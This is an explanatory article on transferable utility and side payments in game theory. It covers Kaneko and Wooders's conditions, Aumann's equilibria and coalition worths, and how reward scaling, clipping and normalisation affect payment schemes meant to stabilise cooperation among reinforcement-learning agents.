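# Transferable utility and side payments: making cooperation stable among learning agents

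## What transferable utility and side payments are

Transferable utility is an assumption in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Utility is a number for how much a participant wants an outcome. It is transferable when the participants share something, usually money, that lowers the giver's utility by one and raises the receiver's by one for each unit handed over. A side payment is a transfer of this kind, made in addition to whatever the game itself gives the players. Economists use the two ideas to work out how people, firms or states can pay one another to cooperate, and machine learning researchers apply them to programs that learn to act alongside one another.

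### The Prisoner's Dilemma with and without a payment

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a failure to cooperate. Two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, meaning that it is best for a player whatever the others do. Two players who both see this get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Game theorists call a game a social dilemma when each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

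Now suppose the players have money, each unit of which is worth one point in the table to them, and a rule requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and pays 2, leaving 1, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. If the other player defects, cooperating brings 0 from the game and 2 from the payment, while defecting brings only 1 because the two payments cancel. Cooperating is now the dominant action, and when both players cooperate, neither pays anything. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect, because without the rule a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

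The payment works because it depends on the action. If A gave B 2 units whatever B did, B's payoff would rise by 2 in every cell, and B would still gain 1 by defecting. The example also makes the large assumption that something forces a defector to pay.

### Two assumptions under one name

The example assumed that the players could pay each other and that money was worth the same to a player whatever else happened. The first assumption, side payments, is part of the rules of the game, while the second, transferable utility, is a property of each player's preferences. The theory needs both, and either can hold without the other. For this reason, the economists Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, call the theory's usual name, "games with side payments", a slight misnomer.

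They give a voting example in which only the rules change. Three voters choose between x and y by majority. Alternative x is worth 10 to each of the first two voters and nothing to the third, while y is worth 15 to the third and nothing to the others. A unit of money is worth one unit of utility to each voter. If they may pay for votes, they can choose x and the first two can each pay the third 5, which leaves the three with 5, 5 and 10. If the law forbids buying votes, utility is still transferable, but the voters may not transfer it, so the only possible results are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15).

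In the opposite case, the rules allow payments, but the value of money to a player depends on how much they have. Suppose A loses 1 unit of utility for each coin it gives B, while B gains 1 unit from the first coin and only 0.5 from the second. Transferring two coins then lowers A's utility by 2 and raises B's by 1.5, so their combined utility falls by 0.5.

The effect of a ban on side payments depends on which outcomes are already available. In another of Kaneko and Wooders's examples, three players divide one dollar by majority vote. They can vote for any possible division, so forbidding further payments removes none of their options.

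In symbols, utility is transferable when each player's utility has the form

U(x, m) = u(x) + m

where x is the outcome of the game, u(x) is the value of that outcome to the player, in units of money, and m is the money the player receives or, if m is negative, gives up. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. The form implies that the amount a player would pay to move from one outcome to another does not depend on how much money the player already holds. In the dilemma, each player would pay up to 1 to replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation, whether rich or poor.

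Transferable utility lets a group divide its total in any way it likes. If the members settle on an outcome x and then pay one another, the payments sum to zero, because whatever one member receives, another pays. The members' utilities therefore always add up to the sum of their u(x). To reach a division of that total that gives each member a share a, each member receives a net payment of m = a − u(x). These payments sum to zero because the shares add up to the total, so the group needs no outside money. From mutual cooperation, with its total of 4, the two players can reach 2 each, 3 and 1, or any other split of 4.

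A group should therefore make its total as large as possible before negotiating shares, since a smaller total always leaves room to make everyone better off. Kaneko and Wooders prove that, for a group of traders, an allocation reaches the largest total exactly when nobody can be made better off without hurting someone else. In the dilemma, a lone defection yields a total of 3. Even if the defector split this equally, each player would get 1.5, less than the 2 each gets when both cooperate.

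*Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, by the economist Martin Shubik (1966), gives an example of how much a group can lose when it has no means of payment. Two people inherit a painting that they may not sell. It is worth 100 to the first heir and 80 to the second, but almost nothing to either if cut in half. If neither can buy the other out, they might toss a coin for it, which gives them expected values of 50 and 40. If they have enough money of the right kind, the first heir can take the painting and pay the second 50. Each then ends up with 50, so the second heir gains 10 over the coin toss and the first loses nothing.

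Players transfer money, and the formula measures each player's utility by that player's own willingness to pay, so the rate of exchange is one for one. This doesn't require anyone to judge that a coin makes two people equally happy. Shubik distinguishes the transferability of utility from its comparability between persons, and Kaneko and Wooders likewise warn against reading the theory as if players transferred satisfaction itself. The formula doesn't determine whether the resulting division is good or fair.

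### Coalitions and equilibria

A coalition is any group of players that can act together, including a single player or all of them. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the largest total payoff its members can secure together. The function v, which assigns a worth to every coalition, is the characteristic function of the game. In the dilemma, a player alone can secure 1 by defecting, and the pair can secure 4. Cooperation creates a gain of 2 over what the players could secure separately, and any bargaining is over that gain. One number per coalition is enough only because the members can divide it freely. If either assumption fails, a coalition has to be described by every combination of payoffs it can reach, and the game is called, a little confusingly, a game without side payments.

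Cooperative game theory studies coalitions. It assumes that members carry out their agreements and treats what each individual does as secondary. Non-cooperative game theory starts from the individual's choice. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect.

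When a game has several stages, a Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose that after the dilemma each player may give up 1 unit to destroy 2 units of the other's. If both threaten to do this to a defector, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium, because a defector would get 3 but then lose 2, and neither player ever has to carry out the threat. But a player who actually faced a defector would do better to keep the unit. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that no player gain from deviating at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches. In this two-stage dilemma, only mutual defection meets that requirement. An unenforced promise of money fails for the same reason, because once the other player has cooperated, the player who made the promise is better off keeping the money.

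### Two meanings of "stable"

People who design payments want the resulting cooperation to be stable, but "stable" has two meanings that can conflict. It can mean that no group of players could get more for itself by leaving the agreement, or that no single agent gains by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs the same.

Mutual cooperation in the dilemma gives each player 2. It is stable as an agreement because a player who leaves can guarantee itself only 1, and the pair has no better outcome to switch to. But it is unstable as behaviour, since each player can gain 1 by defecting while the other cooperates. When both defect, neither can do better by changing only its own action, but the two would switch to cooperation if they could rely on each other.

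In *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, the mathematician Robert Aumann (1960) combined the two demands in the concept of a strong equilibrium, where no coalition can raise the payoff of all its members by changing their strategies while everyone else plays as before. The dilemma has no strong equilibrium when played once, but it does when repeated endlessly, if players care about their average payoff. Aumann calls payoffs acceptable if, for every coalition, the players outside it can keep its members from all getting more. His result is that these are the same as the payoffs of strong equilibria in the endlessly repeated game. The payoffs from mutual cooperation are acceptable because either player can hold a deserter down to 1 by defecting, and no way of playing gives both of them more than 2.

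So repetition can stabilise cooperation without any payments, at least for infinitely patient players. But it does not single out the equal division. If A defects in every second round against a B who always cooperates, A averages 2.5 and B averages 1, and that result is also acceptable. A payment rule can stabilise cooperation within a single round. When a defector must pay 2, mutual cooperation is stable in both senses, because neither player gains by defecting and no joint move improves on 2 each.

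### Reinforcement learners and Markov games

The agents in the later experiments are mostly computer programs that learn by trial and error. A reinforcement learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is simply a number. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It tries to find a policy with a high expected return, the sum of its rewards over time with later ones discounted:

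r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, usually lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 at every step for ever adds up to 20, and a reward of 1 adds up to 10.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes two main ways of learning a policy. In value-based methods, the learner estimates the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Policy-based methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, raising those of actions that led to high returns.

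A learner that plays single rounds of the dilemma against a partner who cooperates half the time earns 1 on average by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Its estimates settle near those values, so it learns to defect without reasoning about dominance. If each defector must pay the other player 2, and the learner adds what it receives to its reward and subtracts what it pays, cooperating averages 2 and defecting 1, and the same learning rule leads to cooperation. Reward plus net payment has the form u(x) + m, with the payment m made in reward instead of money.

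A Markov game extends this to several agents and many steps. It consists of a set of states, a transition function, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. At every step all the agents act, and the current state and their joint action determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Repeated play of the dilemma is a small Markov game, in which the state can be the pair of actions from the round before. In a more complex one, such as a shared fishery, the state is the stock of fish, each boat's reward is its catch, and what all the boats take today determines how many fish there are tomorrow. Defecting in the fishery means overfishing, which is a pattern of behaviour rather than a single action. An agent has to learn this pattern, and a payment rule has to detect it from the actions that the agents take.

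Du and colleagues call a setting mixed-motive when each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Social dilemmas arise in these settings. Learning is harder here than for a single agent because each agent's environment changes as the others learn and update their policies. A payment that makes cooperation worthwhile now may no longer do so after the other agents' policies change.

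### From 1944 to the design of payments

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the cooperative theory in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which introduced the characteristic function. For convenience, they assumed that all participants want a single kind of money, which they can divide and transfer freely and which counts as utility itself. They also used the idea of the core, the set of divisions under which no coalition could get more by acting alone, but Donald Gillies first defined it explicitly in the 1950s, keeping their assumption about money. Aumann's first contribution, *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959), introduced the strong equilibrium and the endlessly repeated game. His short paper *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities* (1960) linked free transferability among three or more players to utility that is linear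 in money. Aumann then studied games in which the players cannot count on such transfers. He and Bezalel Peleg extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution to these games in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*, and Aumann extended Gillies's core to them in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961).

Someone designing payments for a particular group of agents first checks that utility is transferable between them, because otherwise there is no single total to divide. The designer then calculates the worth of each coalition, which shows what each group could demand, and uses these figures to test whether any division of the gains would keep every group in the agreement. If several divisions pass the test, or none does, the designer still has to choose one.

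A division only specifies how much each agent gets, but self-interested agents respond to payments that depend on their actions. Players might promise such payments before they act, or learners might pay one another as they go. They might also agree to a contract, which is a payment rule that is enforced once they accept it, or a designer might add reward from outside. Whichever method the designer uses, the last step is to let the agents search for a strategy that is better for them than cooperating and see whether they find one.

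## Checking that utility can be transferred between the agents

When each player's utility has the form u(x) + m, a group can add up its payoffs and divide the total. A designer can observe players' choices but not their utility functions, so to rely on this formula, the designer has to know which patterns of choice fit it.

### Four conditions on choices

Kaneko and Wooders set out four conditions, in a result that goes back to Kaneko's *Note on transferable utility* (1976). The conditions concern choices between packages (x, m), where x is an outcome and m is an amount of money.

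1. The player can rank any two packages, and the rankings are consistent, so that a player who prefers a first package to a second and the second to a third also prefers the first to the third.
2. For a given outcome, the player always prefers more money to less.
3. Money can make up for any difference between outcomes. If the player prefers (x, m) to (y, n), there is some sum that would make the two packages equally good if it came on top of n.
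4. If (x, m) and (y, n) are equally good, adding the same sum to both leaves them equally good.

A player meets all four conditions exactly when there is a function u such that the player always prefers the package with the larger u(x) + m.

The proof constructs u from the player's willingness to pay, using an arbitrary outcome x₀ as a reference point. By the third condition, for every other outcome x there are two sums m and n for which (x, m) and (x₀, n) are equally good. The proof defines u(x) as the difference n − m, which is what the player would pay to move from x₀ to x. The second and fourth conditions guarantee that this difference is the same for every such pair of sums. Every package (x, m) is then as good as the reference outcome with u(x) + m in money. The player can therefore compare two packages by comparing two sums of money with the outcome held at x₀, and by the second condition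 the larger sum is better.

Kaneko and Wooders call the fourth condition the most essential. It makes a player's willingness to pay independent of how much money the player holds, a property economists call the absence of income effects.

Logarithmic utility breaks this condition. Suppose a player's utility is u(x) + ln m, where m is now all the money the player holds, and u(x) exceeds u(y) by ln 2, or about 0.69. A player holding 100 would pay up to 50 to get x instead of y, because halving the money lowers utility by ln 2. A player with the same utility function who holds 10 would pay no more than 5.

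A transfer between two such players changes their combined utility. If an agent that holds 100 gives 50 to one that holds 10, the first loses ln 100 − ln 50 = 0.69 in utility and the second gains ln 60 − ln 10 = 1.79. The payment alone raises their combined utility by 1.10. The pair therefore has no fixed total utility to divide, because the total depends on who holds the money.

The same function causes little trouble when payments are small compared with what the agents own. If both agents hold 10,000, a payment of 50 lowers the first agent's utility by 0.00501 and raises the second's by 0.00499. Kaneko and Wooders defend the fourth condition as an approximation for players whose incomes are large relative to any transfer in the game. When income effects are too large to ignore, the designer has to use a game without side payments.

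### Games of chance

The four conditions apply only when outcomes are certain. Many games involve chance, and players may also randomise on purpose, so a coalition's worth is often an expected total. Adding up expected payoffs requires one more condition, risk neutrality. A player is risk neutral if, for a given outcome, they are indifferent between a coin toss over two sums of money and receiving the average of those sums for certain.

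A player can meet all four conditions and still value a gamble by the expected square root of u(x) + m. The square root doesn't affect any choice between guaranteed packages, because it rises whenever u(x) + m rises. But a coin toss between 0 and 100 has an expected square root of 5, so this player would exchange it for any guaranteed sum above 25. Two such players who split the coin toss equally would have an expected total of 50, but both would be better off splitting a guaranteed 30 equally.

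Kaneko and Wooders show that risk neutrality removes this possibility. If a player also satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for choice under risk, the player's utility for gambles must be an increasing function φ of u(x) + m, where φ expresses the player's attitude to risk. Under risk neutrality, the value of φ midway between any two points must equal the average of its values at those points. The only increasing functions with this property are straight lines, so u(x) + m itself can serve as the utility for gambles.

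Shubik makes the same distinction in other terms. For transfers without risk, he requires only that the rate at which a player would trade money for other goods not depend on how much money the player holds. Constant marginal utility of money, where each extra coin adds the same utility, is a stronger condition. If x is the amount of a good and y the amount of money, the utility functions x² + y and (x² + y)² imply the same trades, but only the first has constant marginal utility of money.

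People are not risk neutral over large sums. Shubik recalls Daniel Bernoulli's game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ coins if that takes n tosses. The expected prize is infinite because each possible toss adds 1 coin to it, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli proposed a logarithmic utility, which makes the game worth as much as a guaranteed 4 coins. Shubik considers the choice of the logarithm more or less arbitrary but accepts the argument that utility is not linear over a large range.

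Kaneko and Wooders again rely on small stakes to defend risk neutrality. If a game recurs many times, and players can freely borrow and lend amounts that are small relative to their incomes, they can smooth out their gains and losses and need only care about the average. This defence fails if they play the game only once, with a large part of their wealth at stake.

### Why two players are a special case

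The conditions so far apply to each player separately, but one can also start from the transfers and work out what they imply about the players. Aumann proved in 1960 that, in games with at least three players, assuming that utility is transferable without restriction is equivalent to assuming that each player's utility is linear in money. The equivalence fails with two players.

With two players, utility can be transferable without restriction even if it is not linear in money. Unrestricted transferability here means that no payment between players, however large, changes the sum of their utilities. Let t be the money a player has received, negative if the player has paid. Suppose the first player's utility is u₁(t) = f(t), where f is any increasing function, and the second player's is u₂(t) = −f(−t). When the first player receives t, the second receives −t and has a utility of −f(t), so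 the two utilities sum to zero for any such f.

Suppose the first player feels losses twice as strongly as gains, so paying 10 lowers their utility by 20 and receiving 10 raises it by 10. The second player feels gains twice as strongly as losses, so receiving 10 raises their utility by 20 and paying 10 lowers it by 10. Every payment between them leaves the sum of their utilities unchanged, although neither player's utility is linear in money.

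A third player cannot balance payments with both of the others. To balance payments to and from the first player, the third would also have to gain 20 from receiving 10 and lose only 10 from paying it. But then if the second player paid the third 10, the second would lose 10 and the third would gain 20, so the sum would rise.

Suppose payments among three players never change their total utility, and set each player's utility at zero when no money moves. When one player pays another, the payer's loss in utility must equal the recipient's gain. This holds for every pair, so all three players must have the same utility function u, with u(−t) = −u(t). If one player pays a to the second and b to the third, the total stays at zero only if u(a) + u(b) = u(a + b). The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all a and b are u(t) = kt, with a fixed rate k that is the same for everyone.

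The two-player exception also disappears if both players' utility functions are concave, meaning that the enjoyment of an extra coin never grows as the coins add up. If f is concave and curved, −f(−t) curves the other way, so both functions can be concave only if f is a straight line. Peleg (1965), in *Utility functions of money for clear games*, assumed concave utilities and found that a related condition on games played for money requires linearity for coalitions of two or more. A designer whose payments balance between two agents therefore can't assume they will still balance when a third joins.

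### Limits on what a player can pay

The formula puts no lower limit on m, which assumes that every player can pay any amount. Suppose a factory would gain 100 from an expansion that costs each of ten neighbours 9. The expansion raises the total by 10, but the factory has to pay at least 90 to compensate everyone. If it has only 60 and cannot borrow, it cannot make the deal.

Kaneko and Wooders reply that a budget doesn't matter if it is large compared with the value of the game, because no player will accept less than they can secure alone. They concede that this argument is weaker in large games, where a division may require one player to pay many others more in total than that player's budget, which the model leaves out. The amount of money that has to move also depends on the structure of the game. In a market where each buyer trades with one seller, the divisions in the core require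 payments only within the trading pairs.

Agents that pay one another in reward never run out, because a programmer can subtract any number from a learner's reward. If they pay from a stock of tokens instead, the stock limits what they can pay, and the designer has to check whether it covers the largest payment that an agreement might require.

### The objection about comparing people

A coalition's worth is the sum of its members' utilities. Critics of the theory object that adding utilities requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, which many economists consider meaningless.

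An example from Shubik illustrates the objection. Two people share two goods, with two units of each. The first person's utility from x units of the first good and y units of the second is a₁(x² + 2y), and the second person's is a₂(x⁴ + 3y). The constants a₁ and a₂ are scales that neither person's choices determine. If both are 1, the sum of utilities is largest when the second person gets everything. If a₁ is 100 and a₂ is still 1, the sum is largest when the first person gets everything. Maximising the sum therefore has no definite meaning without some way of fixing the scales.

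But the second good can serve as money, because each person's utility rises by a fixed amount with every unit of it. Dividing the first person's utility by 2a₁ and the second's by 3a₂ expresses both in units of that good. This removes the arbitrary constants and leaves x²/2 + y and x⁴/3 + y. The total is now largest when the second person gets both units of the first good, which are worth about 5.3 units of money to that person and only 2 to the other. The second good can go to either person without changing the total, so it can be used for payment.

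Kaneko and Wooders give the same reply in general form. A coalition's worth describes only which payoffs its members can reach, and doesn't assume that they want to maximise a sum. Kaneko and Wooders concede that some methods of choosing a division introduce comparisons later. A practical limitation also remains, since a total in money gives great weight to whoever is willing to pay the most, who may simply be the richest player.

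### Markets in which utility is transferable

Transferability is easiest to check when every payoff consists of the same good. Aumann's *Lectures on Game Theory* describes a market in which each player turns raw materials into a single consumption good. Members of a coalition pool their materials, and the coalition's worth is the most of that good they can produce. If the players care only about how much of the good they get, giving another player one unit of it transfers one unit of payoff.

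Ordinary markets have many goods, and Shubik looked for conditions under which utility is still transferable. One is that some good enters everyone's utility linearly, like money in the formula. Another is that everyone has the same tastes and wants goods in proportions that do not change with income. For example, suppose two people each have the utility √(xy), where x and y are their amounts of two goods, and there are 100 units of each good. In an efficient division, each person holds equal amounts of both goods, say 30 of each for one and 70 of each for the other. Their utilities are then 30 and 70. Transferring one unit of each good lowers one person's utility by 1 and raises the other's by 1. Transferring only one of the goods would not shift utility one-for-one.

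Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, found the condition that covers both cases. Subject to some regularity conditions, a market game has transferable utility if and only if each person's indirect utility has what economists call the Gorman polar form. Indirect utility is the highest utility a person can reach with a given income at given prices, and the form is

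Vᵢ(p, w) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)w

where p stands for the prices, w for the person's income and i for the person. The first term may differ from person to person, but b(p) must be the same for all. At given prices, an extra coin of income then raises everyone's utility by the same amount, whether they are rich or poor.

Real economies meet this condition at best approximately. Shubik thought the approximation reasonable for decisions that are small relative to total wealth. He argued, among other things, that people fall into a few classes with roughly similar tastes, and that trustees and companies, who handle much of the money in a modern economy, probably value it more linearly than individuals do. The assumption can also be tested against behaviour. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2011), in *Is utility transferable?*, approach this through revealed preference, which infers what people want from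 what they choose.

### Reward scale as an exchange rate

A reinforcement learner is trained to maximise its expected sum of rewards. If payments enter that sum unchanged, its objective is linear in them and risk-neutral, so it seems to pass the check. But programmers often rescale, normalise or clip rewards to make training easier, and the effect depends on whether they do so before or after adding the payment.

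The Prisoner's Dilemma in which each defector pays 2 shows the difference. In the table, B cooperates and the programmer processes only A's rewards. Clipping replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1.

| Processing of A's reward | If A cooperates | If A defects | A's better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Multiply by 10, then add payment | 20 | 28 | Defect |
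| Add payment, then multiply by 10 | 20 | 10 | Cooperate |
| Clip, then add payment | 1 | −1 | Cooperate |
| Add payment, then clip | 1 | 1 | Neither |

Multiplying A's game reward by 10 before adding the payment means that A gains 10 by defecting instead of 1, so a payment of 2 no longer outweighs the gain. The multiplier corresponds to Shubik's constant a₁, but here it affects A's choices because it sets an exchange rate at which A would give up 10 units of payment for one point in the original table.

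The exchange rate can change which outcome the pair should aim for. In units of payment, mutual cooperation now gives A 20 and B 2, a total of 22. If A defects while B cooperates, A gets 30 and B gets nothing. A could then pay B 5, leaving them with 25 and 5, and both would be better off than under mutual cooperation. A designer who calculated worths from the original table would try to stabilise the wrong outcome.

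Multiplying A's reward by 10 after adding the payment doesn't affect A's choices, because it scales the payment and the game reward equally. But A's recorded return then falls by 10 for each unit it pays, while B's rises by 1, so the designer should add up the agents' returns from before the multiplication.

If the programmer clips A's reward after adding the payment, A gets 1 whichever action it takes, so the payment no longer gives it an incentive. This violates Kaneko and Wooders's second condition, because more money is no longer better above the clipping limit. Clipping before adding the payment preserves the payment but distorts the game. If the programmer clips both agents' rewards in the same way, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each give both agents 1, and cooperation no longer appears to create any gain to divide.

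Normalisation usually means subtracting a running average from each reward and dividing by a running estimate of the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If the programmer normalises before adding the payment, the exchange rate drifts during training. As the agents settle into cooperation, each gets 2 in nearly every round and the standard deviation shrinks. Once it falls below 0.5, the gain of 1 from defecting is worth more than 2 after normalisation, which exceeds the payment, so the agents again do better by defecting. Cooperation itself causes this problem, which is separate from the difficulty of learning while the other agents change. Normalising after adding the payment keeps the exchange rate fixed, although subtracting an average can still alter an agent's choices if its actions affect how long an episode lasts.

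### Payments over time and payments in kind

Agents with different discount factors value a delayed payment differently. A payment of 1 unit in ten steps is worth 0.35 now to an agent with γ = 0.9 and 0.90 to an agent with γ = 0.99. Suppose the patient agent pays the impatient one 1 unit now and receives 2 units back after ten steps. The impatient agent gains 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, and the patient one gains 1.81 − 1 = 0.81.

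Two agents with different discount factors can both profit from a loan between them, although nothing in the game has changed, and a loan ten times as large would bring ten times the profit. If nothing limits what agents can pay, the pair's total utility has no maximum, so its worth is undefined. A common discount factor removes the problem. Requiring agents to pay at the same step as the action they are rewarding rules out explicit loans, but agents with different discount factors still value the same series of payments differently.

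Agents may also make side payments in goods they use in the game, such as food, fuel or computing time. An agent with one apple may lose 1 point of reward by giving it away, while an agent that already has plenty gains only 0.2 from receiving it. The transfer lowers their combined reward by 0.8 points, just as moving money between players with logarithmic utility changes their combined utility. If some of the good spoils in transit, every payment adds to the loss, and the best agreement may be one that transfers as little of the good as possible.

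Transferability is also hard to check for a language-model agent. Its instructions may mention an account balance, but there may be no formula connecting that balance to anything the agent was trained to pursue. As with people, the designer can learn whether the agent values money, and at what rate, only from its choices.

### What to check before designing payments

Before calculating what any group is worth, a designer can run the following tests.

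- Find two packages of outcome and money that an agent treats as equally good, then add the same sum to both. If the agent now prefers one of them, its choices depend on how much it holds.
- Offer a coin toss between two sums and, as the alternative, their average for certain. An agent that consistently prefers one of the two is not risk neutral, and expected totals will misstate what a group can achieve.
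- Compare the largest payment an agreement could require with what the payer holds. If the budget is too small, agents will turn down or default on deals that would raise the total.
- Follow one unit of payment through the code to the reward that each learner receives. If the processing comes first, measure game rewards in units of payment. If the payment makes no difference to the final reward, look for clipping.
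- Record the scale of the game reward relative to the payment throughout training. A drifting scale shows up as cooperation that breaks down although the rules and the nominal payment have stayed the same.
- Let agents exchange payments at different dates with no game attached. If both can gain, their discount factors differ.
- Move the good used for payment between agents with large and small stocks of it. The giver's loss and the receiver's gain will differ if its value doesn't survive the transfer.

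## Working out what each group of agents can secure

Once all payoffs are in units of payment, a designer can work out the worth of each coalition. The rules of a game specify what each player gets for every combination of actions, including the actions of players outside the coalition, so calculating a coalition's worth requires an assumption about what the outsiders will do.

### The largest total a coalition can guarantee

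Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the outsiders do their worst. The members of a coalition S choose a joint strategy, everyone else acts so as to make the members' total as small as possible, and v(S) is the largest total the members can guarantee. Kaneko and Wooders give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

v(S) = max_σ min_τ Σ hᵢ(σ, τ)

where σ is a joint strategy of the members, τ is a joint strategy of all the other players, and the sum adds up the members' expected payoffs hᵢ. A joint strategy may be a lottery over combinations of actions, so the members can toss a coin and act together on the result. Payments between members cancel out and don't appear in the formula.

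In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula gives the worths already found, 1 for each player alone and 4 for the pair.

In Kaneko and Wooders's voting game, the first two voters value x at 10 each and can guarantee 20 by voting for it together. Either of them can guarantee 15 with the third voter, who values y at 15. A single voter can guarantee nothing, because the other two may choose the alternative worth nothing to that voter. All three together can reach 20.

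In some games, a coalition's worth can be calculated without assuming how outsiders will act. In a market, for example, outsiders can refuse to trade with a coalition, but they can't affect what its members do with their own goods. So the coalition's worth is the largest total value its members can reach by exchanging those goods among themselves.

Two coalitions S and T with no members in common never lose by merging. Each can keep using the strategy that guarantees its own worth, so the merged coalition secures at least v(S) + v(T). Game theorists call this property superadditivity. A designer can use it to check computed worths, because any figures that violate it must contain an error.

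### A public goods game with three players

Three players each have 1 unit, which they can keep or contribute to a common pool. An organiser multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three, so each contributed unit gives every player 0.5, whether or not they contributed. Outsiders can hurt a coalition most by keeping their units.

| Members in the coalition | Cost of one contribution | Return to the members | Worth |
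|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A single player loses 0.5 by contributing its unit, so it secures the most by keeping it. A pair gets back exactly what it contributes, so it ends up with 2 whatever it does. Only all three together can make a profit, and they maximise it by contributing everything.

If all three players contribute their units, each gets 1.5. No group could do better on its own, since a single player can secure only 1 and a pair only 2, less than the 1.5 and 3 they get now. But a player who keeps the unit while the others contribute gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Keeping is better by 0.5 whatever the others do, so it is the dominant action.

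The worth of 1 applies to a player who leaves openly and whose former partners then stop contributing. A player who breaks the agreement without leaving openly benefits from the others' continuing contributions. A division can therefore satisfy every group without giving any player a reason to carry it out.

A payment that depends on actions gives players a reason to contribute. Suppose anyone who keeps a unit pays 0.6, split equally between the other two players. A player who keeps a unit while the others contribute now gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, less than the 1.5 from contributing. If the other two keep theirs, a player who contributes gets 0.5 from the pool and 0.6 in payments, for a total of 1.1. A player who also keeps a unit pays 0.6, receives 0.6 and ends up with 1. Any payment above 0.5 makes contributing the dominant strategy.

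Two players can't profit by breaking the agreement together either. If the third player contributes, the two get a combined 3 from the game whether they keep or contribute, but if they keep, they also have to pay the third player.

### Moving first and moving second

In the formula, the coalition chooses its strategy first and the outsiders respond. With transferable utility, the coalition could secure no more by responding to the outsiders instead, provided that both sides can randomise.

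In one simple game, two members of a coalition and one outsider each choose the left or the right door. The pair gets 4 in total if both members choose the same door and the outsider chooses the other, and 0 otherwise. If the pair must commit to a door first, the outsider chooses the same door and the pair gets 0. If the outsider must commit first, the pair chooses the other door and gets 4.

The gap closes when each side can toss a coin. If the members toss one coin and both go to the door it indicates, they get 4 half the time whatever the outsider does, for an average of 2. The outsider can hold them to the same average by tossing a coin as well.

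The calculation of v(S) treats the coalition's members as one player who maximises their total and everyone else as a second player who minimises it. This is a finite two-person game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the coalition's worth is the same whether it moves first or second.

To secure the worth in the formula, the members must be able to randomise together. If each tosses a separate coin, both pick the door the outsider didn't choose only a quarter of the time, so they average 1. No other way of randomising separately guarantees more. Reinforcement learners usually sample their actions independently, so they may need a shared random signal that outsiders can't see.

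### Groups that cannot pay one another

If side payments are impossible, a single total no longer describes what a coalition can do. In the voting game, the first and third voters are together worth 15. With payments, they could choose y and have the third voter pay the first 7, leaving them with 7 and 8. Without payments, x gives them 10 and 0, and y gives them 0 and 15. A coin toss between the two gives them expected payoffs of 5 and 7.5, and no lottery gives them 7 and 8.

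In 1961, Aumann replaced the number v(S) with the set of all payoff lists that the coalition can achieve. He credits the basic ideas to joint work with Peleg, with whom he had announced most of the results in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*. Among other things, he requires that if two lists are in the set, every average of them is too, and that if a list is in the set, so is every list that gives the members less. When separate coalitions combine, they must still be able to achieve whatever they could achieve before. Classical games are the special case in which the set contains every list whose payoffs to the members add up to at most v(S).

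Whether a coalition can "achieve" a list depends on whether its members may adapt to what the outsiders do. Aumann distinguishes two meanings:

- A coalition is α-effective for a list of payoffs if it has a single joint strategy that gives each member at least the listed amount, whatever the others do.
- A coalition is β-effective for the list if, for every joint strategy of the others, it has some reply that gives each member at least the listed amount.

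A coalition that is α-effective is also β-effective, because the strategy that makes it α-effective works as a reply to anything the other players do. Aumann shows with a three-player game that the converse can fail. Players 1 and 2 form a coalition with two joint actions, and player 3 also has two actions. Each cell gives the payoffs of players 1 and 2.

| | Player 3 chooses left | Player 3 chooses right |
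|---|---|---|
| **Coalition chooses top** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Coalition chooses bottom** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

The coalition chooses bottom if it knows that player 3 will choose left, and top if it knows that player 3 will choose right. Either way, both members get 0. If player 3 randomises, choosing left with probability q, the coalition can choose top with probability 1 − q, which again gives both members 0 on average. The coalition is therefore β-effective for (0, 0).

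But no single strategy guarantees 0 to both. If the coalition ever chooses top, player 3 can hurt player 2 by choosing left, and if it ever chooses bottom, player 3 can hurt player 1 by choosing right. The most the coalition can guarantee to both members equally is −0.5 each, which it does by choosing top half the time.

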